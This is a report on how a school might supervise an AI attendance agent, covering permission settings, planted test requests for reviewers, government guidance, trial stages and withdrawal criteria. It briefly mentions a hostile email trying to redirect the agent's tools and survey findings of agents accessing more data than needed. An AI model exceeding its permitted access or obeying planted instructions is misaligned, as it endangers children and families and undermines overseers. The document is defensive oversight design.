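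US clinical laboratories have to analyse test samples whose correct results are withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the staff who review flagged agent activity at AI companies. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

At the school, the safeguarding lead could write the test requests and the software could mix them in with the real ones. A test request must have no connection to the mail service, so that nothing is sent if the officer approves it. The software should reveal the test as soon as the officer answers, or the officer may try to phone a family that doesn't exist. If one real message in 200 is harmful, the officer sees about seven harmful ones in a term, and adding 20 harmful test messages would raise the total to about 27.

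Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may later use the results of planted requests in performance reviews. Officers who expect this may resent the tests or concentrate on passing them. An officer who refuses every doubtful message will catch all the planted errors but leave many families uninformed, so the school also has to count wrong refusals. It can make the tests harder to recognise by basing them on its own past mistakes.

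Small samples are another reason not to punish people for low scores. An officer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 58% to 92%. If several officers miss the same planted court order, the approval screen is more likely to be the cause than the officers are. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining.

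The tests add only about 20 minutes a term to the officer's work. But writing 20 realistic requests, at ten minutes each, would take the safeguarding lead more than three hours.

### What governments ask of organisations

Singapore launched its framework for agents on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It advises organisations to:

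- divide responsibilities among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users
- settle suppliers' obligations in contracts
- require approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions
- train reviewers to recognise an agent's common failures
- audit whether their oversight still works

For high-risk actions, Singapore's IMDA suggests that organisations can require reviewers to give a written reason whether they approve or reject a request. This avoids the bias towards approval that arises when only rejections need a reason. But IMDA's advice on oversight sets no limit on how many requests one person may handle, so an organisation could follow it and still overload its reviewer.

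Government of Canada guidance is stricter about approvals. It says a person should confirm any action that sends, publishes, spends or updates records, unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. All 21 of the school's messages would need approval. Entries like the girl's would too, because even though a false one is easy to correct, it can stop the school from looking for a missing child. The guidance also recommends that experts occasionally do the agent's work by hand. Comparing their results with the agent's may show that the agent needs correcting or that the staff are out of practice.

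In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance, led by the Australian Cyber Security Centre. CISA (2026), one of the US agencies, names "accountability gaps" among the risks of agents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks. A school would find it hard to describe messages about missing children as low-risk. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

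The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the Australian Government on technology, wants staff at government agencies to be able to monitor agents in real time and to adjust, pause or stop them. The agency's own division of roles is simple enough for a school to copy. According to a page from ANU Cybernetics, each IT system has an accountable owner, and each use of AI has an executive sponsor and an entry in a register.

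### What organisations do in practice

The broadest figures come from a survey by Delinea, which sells identity-security products. THE Journal's *Survey Identifies Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) reports that Delinea questioned 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries, all at organisations with at least 500 employees that were using or testing AI.

| What the leaders said about their organisation | Share |
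|---|---|
| It has a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents may access | 99.7% |
| It checks AI access against the policy in real time | About 51% |
| It could detect in real time when an agent accessed data outside its intended scope | 19% |
| In the past year, an AI tool or agent had accessed more sensitive data than it needed, or they suspected it had | 87% |

Delinea has a commercial interest in finding a gap between policies and controls, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the gap is very large, and the leaders had little reason to make their own controls look weak.

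Half of the leaders also said their organisations use an employee's existing permissions as the boundary for what an agent can access. IMDA similarly advises that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have, but it recommends granting only what the task needs. An officer who has worked at the school for 15 years may still have access to files from three earlier jobs, and the agent does not need those files.

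Independent evidence about daily practice comes mostly from software development. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and Passi said that people must review the automated tests for an agent's code and be "100% responsible" for them, but that nobody then needs to look at the code itself. That duty is clear and manageable if the tests cover everything that matters. A school has no automated test for whether a mother's message explains her daughter's absence, so someone still has to read it.

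## What would supervision of an agent look like in a school?

In the running example, an attendance officer with half an hour to spare has to review the agent's work. A school also has supervision problems that a software company doesn't. The agent handles the records of children, who had no say in its use. Some have a parent who must not learn where they are. Families who dislike the agent can't easily change schools, and the school has to record attendance whatever they think of the software. Pupils may also have their own agents.

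### What guidance tells schools about agents

The Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2026) covers two of the attendance agent's jobs. It says AI can help with messages to families but advises that a person review every message for accuracy. For attendance interventions, it calls for explicit protocols with risk tiers, safety and fairness reviews, and human oversight. It also cautions that early-warning systems can disguise bias.

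Under the Illinois State Board of Education's guidance, AI should not independently determine discipline, special education eligibility or other high-stakes decisions "without documented human review" (quoted in Illinois Lawyer Now's *ISBE Has Issued 408 Pages of AI Guidance*, 2026). The board says the guidance creates no statewide mandates for classroom use of AI, so much depends on what each district adopts.

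The advice on messages suits a secretary who drafts a letter with a chatbot and reads it before sending. An agent that can send dozens of messages in a minute raises other questions, such as whose account it uses, who can stop it, and what happens when nobody is free to review its work.

The University of Kansas wants its IT staff to review custom agents, and any connections they have to other companies' software, before anyone deploys them. It tells staff not to let agents control a logged-in session in critical systems such as HR and finance. Units that want to automate official work, including grading and admissions, should first go through a documented review. The University of Missouri System tells staff not to open the teaching platform Canvas with an unapproved agent, and to consult IT before using one with a university account.

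A rule about unapproved agents doesn't cover agents added to software the school has already approved. Canvas now has its own agent, according to GovTech's *AI Agents in Education*. An instructor can type "grant this student an extension", and the agent changes the due date, creates a reminder for the student and reminds the instructor to grade the work separately. A school that approved Canvas years ago may never have considered whether an agent should change records or set up messages.

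Microsoft published a guide for schools and families, *Understanding AI for Schools*, on 2 December 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026) describes its data protections and a setting that limits students to a study mode in Copilot Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. This setting controls a student's conversation but doesn't affect what a staff member's agent can send. THE Journal's *Redesigned Microsoft Copilot Will Build Apps and Work on Its Own* (2026) also reports that users will be able to give work to an agent that continues after they log off. A separate Microsoft toolkit for education leaders has a chapter on using, building and deploying agents.

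### Training and policy lag behind use

Many school staff started using AI before anyone trained them. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) cites a Center for Democracy & Technology survey in which 85% of teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from their school.

*Addressing the Reality Gap* (Fournier and Łodzikowski, 2026) collects figures from other surveys. One found that 60% of teachers used AI for work that year, though the exact level is uncertain. By late 2024, 48% of US districts said they had trained teachers in AI. In the first half of 2025, 35% of district leaders said they trained students, and more than 80% of students said no teacher had explicitly taught them to use it. PACE, a California education research centre, also found in interviews with districts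 that individual use often outpaces coordinated policy and support.

These figures cover AI in general and mostly predate the mass-market agents of autumn 2026. EdTech Magazine's *Writing and Updating K–12 AI Use Policies That Meet the Moment* (2026) says that many schools are moving from chatbots to agents and that policy isn't keeping pace. The magazine belongs to CDW, which sells technology to schools, so it has an interest in describing adoption as rapid. Even a well-trained teacher has probably learned to check a chatbot's facts, which is little preparation for checking who an agent is messaging or cutting off its access.

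Fournier and Łodzikowski note that one company may supply the language model and another the software that lets it act, and that the school has obligations concerning both. A school policy that approves "Claude" or "Copilot" by name does not specify which tools the product can call.

### The agent's account and access

In the school of 900 pupils, the attendance agent should have its own account, which makes it easier to stop, and only these tools:

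- list the pupils absent today, with each pupil's total for the term
- read a mailbox that families use only for absence messages
- set today's reason for absence, from a fixed list
- request a standard note by giving a pupil number and a note number
- save a draft reply or a proposed meeting for the officer
- pass a family's message to the officer, or to the safeguarding lead as an alert if a child may be in danger

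For a standard note, the agent supplies only the two numbers. Ordinary software finds the cleared contact and fills in the wording. The agent can't enter an address or add a sentence, so a hostile email can't make it use this tool to send a child's details to a stranger. At worst, the email could cause the child's family to receive the wrong standard note.

The agent cannot browse the web, read welfare notes or edit contact details. Before launch, the safeguarding lead enters every court order in the records system, including any that exist only on paper. Each entry blocks the named adult and puts a hold marker on the child's record. The sending software checks for both, and the agent never sees the order. When a new order arrives, someone must enter it before the next run or pause the agent.

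The deputy head owns the agent and signs off on its limits, and a named delegate does this when the deputy head is away. The officer reviews the agent's actions. The other roles follow the division described earlier.

### What runs, what waits and what never happens

Each action has one of four settings. *Run* means the software carries out the action without asking. *Draft* means the agent prepares text for a member of staff to edit and send. *Wait* means the software holds a complete action until the officer decides. *Never* means the agent has no tool for the action.

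| Action | Setting | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard absence note | Run | Pupil marked absent today, cleared contact, no hold marker; one note of each kind per pupil per day |
| Standard note that fails one of those checks | Wait | Goes on the telephone list if nobody decides within ten minutes |
| Free-text reply to a family | Draft | The officer sends it from the office account |
| Record a reason that a family states plainly | Run | Today only; the log keeps the old value and the family's words |
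| Record a reason from an unclear message | Wait | The request shows the full message |
| Change an earlier day's record or a contact | Never | Staff do this |
| Message that suggests a child may be in danger | Run, as an internal alert only | The safeguarding lead receives the original words; any reply comes from staff |
| Add or remove a welfare flag, or refer a family to another service | Never | The safeguarding lead decides |
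| Message to a restricted contact | Never | The sending software blocks the adult by every route |
| Meeting about repeated absence | Wait | The officer reviews the booking and invitation together, once a week |
| Message to a class, year group or the whole school | Never | Staff write and send these |
| Grades | Never | No connection to the gradebook |
| Discipline, including penalties for absence | Never | Staff decide and record their reasons |

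The agent can send an internal alert without approval because a false alert takes up only a minute of the safeguarding lead's time, while a delayed one could do much more harm. The agent will miss some worrying messages, so its alerts can't replace staff who know the families.

The school also changes who receives a standard note. In the original arrangement, the agent wrote only to families who had not been in touch, so a false entry had no recipient who might complain. Now every absence produces a note. Families who have written receive this one:

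> We have recorded that you know about Maya's absence today. If you do not know where she is, call the office now.

When a mother writes that she doesn't know whether her daughter's father is bringing the girl in, the agent should refer her message to the officer. If it misreads the message and changes the record instead, the note gives her a chance to catch the error while it still matters. Some parents won't read the note, and others will find it a nuisance, but it lets somebody outside the office question a change they otherwise wouldn't see.

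The note always goes to the cleared contact on file, even if someone else sent the message. Suppose Mark Reed, the father barred by a court, emails to ask whether Daniel is in school. An automatic reply to the sender would answer his question. The software should therefore pass any message from an unrecognised or blocked address to the officer, without replying or drafting a reply.

Sending standard notes without approval conflicts with the Illinois advice that a person review all communication. Reviewing a template doesn't confirm that Maya is absent today, though a district could argue that staff have already reviewed the wording. The earlier calculation also supports sending such notes automatically. A school that follows the Illinois advice strictly should hold the standard notes for approval as a batch. Checking 34 notes at ten seconds each adds about six minutes to the officer's morning.

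The Illinois guidance also calls for human review of translations. The school can do most of this review in advance by having a fluent speaker check each standard note in each language the school uses, so that the agent never translates one when it sends a message.

### An ordinary day and a day with 200 absences

Suppose 40 pupils are absent. The software sends 34 standard notes and holds six. Two of the held cases involve unclear messages, one involves a hold marker, and one involves a telephone number that changed this week. In the other two, the families have asked for a person to handle their messages. At two minutes each, the six cases take 12 minutes.

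Each day, the officer also opens ten automatic entries at random and compares each with the family's message, which takes about five minutes. If one entry in 200 is false, the officer will find one about every 20 school days. This check is too slow to protect a particular child, but it shows whether the agent is getting worse.

| | 40 absences | 200 absences |
|---|---|---|
| Standard notes sent automatically | 34 | 170 |
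| Cases held | 6 | 30 |
| Review at two minutes each | 12 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Random sample | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Officer's uninterrupted time | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Shortfall | None | 35 minutes |

Two hundred absences in a school of 900 could mean flu, a year-group trip or registers that failed to load. In the last two cases, the agent would frighten 170 families for nothing. The software should hold every note when absences pass 80, twice the ordinary number, until a person has checked the registers. The check might take five minutes, and it prevents the largest mistake the agent could still make with valid permissions.

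If the absences are real, the officer releases the standard notes and calls in a second trained reviewer. The software puts children whose whereabouts are unknown at the top of the queue. If 12 of the 30 cases involve such children, one person can finish those in 24 minutes, and the rest can wait until late morning. The officer can also skip that day's random sample.

The school must not send held notes unread just to clear the queue. They are the 30 cases that failed a check, and on a day like this the officer is least likely to notice a mistake afterwards. If no second reviewer is available, whoever is free telephones the families in order of risk, as the school would have done without an agent.

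The software may also hold a larger share of cases, because families writing in a hurry, with two sick children, may send less clear messages. If it held a quarter of cases instead of 15%, the officer would have 50 to review, which would take an hour and 40 minutes.

### A staged start

Microsoft's *Built for the complexity of education* (2026) advises schools to begin with a single workflow and expand as their controls and confidence mature. The Illinois guidance similarly favours bounded trials that end in a decision to continue, expand, pause or stop. For the attendance agent, the stages could look like this:

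| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Read only, about 22 school days | Propose reasons and notes that nobody acts on | No unclear message treated as an explanation in 600 messages |
| Drafts, about 18 school days | Prepare notes and entries that the officer approves | No wrong child, recipient or fact in 600 standard notes; every test message to a blocked adult fails |
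| Limited sending, about 20 school days | Send standard notes for one year group | Stop works during a live batch; silent families get a telephone call; the log matches the sent folder |
| Whole school | Everything marked "run" in the table of actions | Continued sampling and planted errors |

The agent must have a contract behind it even in the read-only stage, because the pupils' data already reaches the supplier.

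During that stage, the officer handles absences as usual without seeing the agent's proposals. Software lists the cases where the officer and the agent disagree, and the deputy head reads the original messages to decide which was right. The deputy also reads some cases where they agreed, since both could be wrong. From these checks the school learns how often its officer misreads a message, which is the fair benchmark for the agent.

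If about 27 families write each day, the school collects 600 messages in 22 days. As in the earlier calculation, if the agent reads all 600 correctly, the school can be about 95% confident that it misreads fewer than one in 200. Even at that rate, the agent could make a false entry every seven or eight school days, so the school would still need the notes to families and the random sample. If the agent makes one error in the first 600, the school needs about 950 messages in total, with no second error, to reach the same confidence. If the school changes the agent's instructions to fix the error, it has to restart the count.

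The agent can also work badly for one group of families even if the overall figure is good. If only 60 of the 600 messages are in Spanish, finding no errors in them shows only that the error rate for Spanish messages is probably below one in 20. The Illinois guidance recommends regular checks of error patterns and results for different groups of pupils. Until the school has enough evidence for a language, it can have the officer read every message in that language.

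One year group produces only about seven standard notes a day, too few to prove that the error rate is low. But sending notes on this limited scale does test things that drafts can't, such as whether families understand the notes and whether someone phones the families who don't reply.

The three trial stages take about 60 school days. An agent that starts in early September would be ready for the whole school around December, when winter illness fills the queue, so the school might sensibly limit it to one year group until spring.

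### What families are told

Families should hear about the agent before it sends anything. The Illinois State Board of Education suggests that districts publish which tools they have approved, what each is for, how they protect data, and whom to contact with questions. For this agent, a one-page letter can explain that:

- software reads messages sent to the absence mailbox and records the reasons families give
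- it sends standard notes, which say that they are automatic
- it can't see welfare notes, change grades or decide on penalties
- software may draft a personal reply, but staff read every complaint and check each reply before they send it
- any family can ask for a person to handle its messages, without giving a reason

Keeping the last promise takes staff time. If 5% of families ask for a person, staff will have to handle about two of the day's 40 absences, which is why the ordinary day allows for two. If half of them ask, the officer will have 20 such cases and the arrangement will fail. The school should then accept that many families don't want the agent and stop using it.

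A family that asks to deal with a person should also be able to keep its messages away from the agent. If the messages arrive in the absence mailbox, the agent may read them before staff do. The simplest solution is a separate address or telephone number that the agent's account can't reach.

The letter should give a number to call if a note is wrong. If the agent makes a serious mistake, the school should tell the families affected what happened, without waiting for them to ask.

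### When to withdraw the agent

The deputy head should write the grounds for withdrawal before launch, when nobody has yet grown used to the time saved. The school should stop the agent the same day if:

- a message reaches a restricted adult
- staff fail to look for a missing child because of a false entry
- a stop or a refusal doesn't take effect
- the agent's log and the mail service's records disagree and nobody can explain why

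The agent stays off until someone outside the chain of approval has found the cause. It then restarts in the drafts stage.

Other problems justify moving back a stage without stopping the agent. Examples are a new model from the supplier, a rise in false entries in the random sample, and an officer who misses several planted errors. If no trained reviewer is at work, the agent should not send anything that day.

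The school should also set an end date, such as the last day of the summer term. The agent stops on that date unless the head teacher decides to renew it based on the year's figures.

### Pupils' own agents

The school can set limits for its own agent but has little control over the ones that pupils bring. According to GovTech, Einstein, an agent from the startup Companion, connects to Canvas and completes a student's assignments automatically. The University of Missouri System describes a demonstration in which an OpenAI agent signed in to Canvas, looked up what was due, and completed a quiz and a short written task.

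The pupil nominally supervises such an agent but may want it to do what the school forbids. The agent can also expose other people's data. Missouri warns that an agent in a student's session may pick up restricted information such as the class roster, so a pupil who wanted help with one essay could pass classmates' names to a company that has no contract with the school.

Missouri and Kansas recommend locked-down browsers for some online tests. Missouri also suggests paper quizzes, more in-class work, and short recordings in which students explain how they did an assignment. These measures don't require teachers to detect an agent, so they are more dependable than guessing from an essay's style whether a student used one. Missouri warns that paranoia threatens a teacher's relationship with students at least as much as AI does.

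Agents at home could affect attendance too. Pupils already forge notes from their parents, and an agent with access to a parent's email could write a convincing one and answer the school's follow-up. The school should acknowledge each note by text to the parent's phone, so that a compromised email account isn't enough to excuse an absence.

A parent's own agent might also give a mistaken explanation. It could see "dentist" in the family calendar and tell the school that the child has an appointment, when the appointment was for someone else. If the school's agent accepted this, no adult would have checked the explanation. The standard note for an unexplained absence should ask the parent to confirm personally that they know where the child is. Software can't guarantee that a person, rather than an agent, answers the note, so staff should telephone about young children and any pupil with a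 hold marker.

### The case for keeping agents out

Some educators and parents would reject an agent in a school even with supervision. The Massachusetts Teachers Association, which represents 117,000 educators, wants AI kept out of public education "until we fully understand its risks and dangers" (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech*, 2026). The union argues that technology companies experiment on students and collect their data, and that education depends on human relationships. It also wants to protect jobs and professional judgement.

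Parents have already won restrictions. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that in September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools that students use in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced broad limits for students of all ages. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium, called the standard Microsoft accepted from the unions "a giant nothingburger".

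Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*, a model policy for districts, would require independent evidence before a school gives pupils an AI product. It cites an April 2026 statement, signed by more than 250 experts and organisations, that called for a five-year pause on student-facing generative AI.

Most of these proposals concern tools that pupils use, so they may not cover an office agent. But the objections about data and relationships still apply. When an officer calls about an absence, a parent may mention an eviction or a frightened child. A standard note doesn't invite that conversation, and an error log won't show that it was missed.

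A common reply is that AI is coming anyway. A district leader in *How one district is setting guardrails around AI innovation* (Ward, 2026) says that schools can choose only between guided and ungoverned AI. This is persuasive for chatbots, which staff and pupils can use on their own phones, but less so for the attendance agent, which needs connected accounts that an administrator can refuse. Browser agents are harder to keep out, but a school can forbid them and block many of them on its own machines.

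Schools that refuse AI features can still lose other services. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Google plans to give schools an on/off switch for AI. Keierleber adds that Google told districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. Schools need to be able to deny an agent one power, such as sending messages, without losing unrelated services.

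Critics could also say that the school doesn't need an agent for this job. Ordinary attendance software can send a fixed note about every absent pupil, and a web form with a list of reasons would make many families' messages easy to process. *District HR leaders* (Merod, 2026) describes a more limited use of AI at Fairfax County Public Schools in Virginia, which had AI write a program to extract and order information from more than 40,000 employee records. Staff can inspect and test such a program before it runs, and its steps don't change when someone sends an unusual email.

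GovTech's examples of administrative savings are stronger evidence for automation in general than for today's agents. The Illinois Institute of Technology cut transcript processing from about a month to a day, and a financial-aid tracker at Highline College reduced enquiries about applications by 75%. Both systems date from 2023, and an Amazon specialist quoted in the same article says early agents struggled with more than a few steps.

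By a rough calculation, the agent might add little. If ordinary software sent the notes, the officer would read all 27 messages from families. The 25 clear ones would take 30 seconds each, and the six awkward cases would take two minutes each, as before. With the agent, the officer handles the six cases and checks the random sample. Supervision also takes about nine and a half minutes of other staff time a day, which covers the deputy head's half hour a week and the work on planted errors.

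| Staff time | 40 absences | 200 absences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software; officer reads every message | About 25 minutes | About 123 minutes |
| Attendance agent with full supervision | About 27 minutes | About 75 minutes |

The agent saves no time on an ordinary day and about 48 minutes on the worst days, when families most need a quick answer. A school that expects only a few such days a year would do better with ordinary software and a colleague who can help in an emergency. A larger school, or one whose families write long messages in many languages, might decide differently.

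A better reply to the critics compares the agent with the office as it is now. A tired officer also misreads messages, and an understaffed office may not contact anyone until noon. During the read-only stage, the school can measure both sets of errors without putting a child at risk from the agent's decisions. If the agent finds missing children sooner and misreads no more messages than the staff do, the school has a reason to use it even if it saves no time. If not, the critics are right about that school, and the officer should keep reading the messages.
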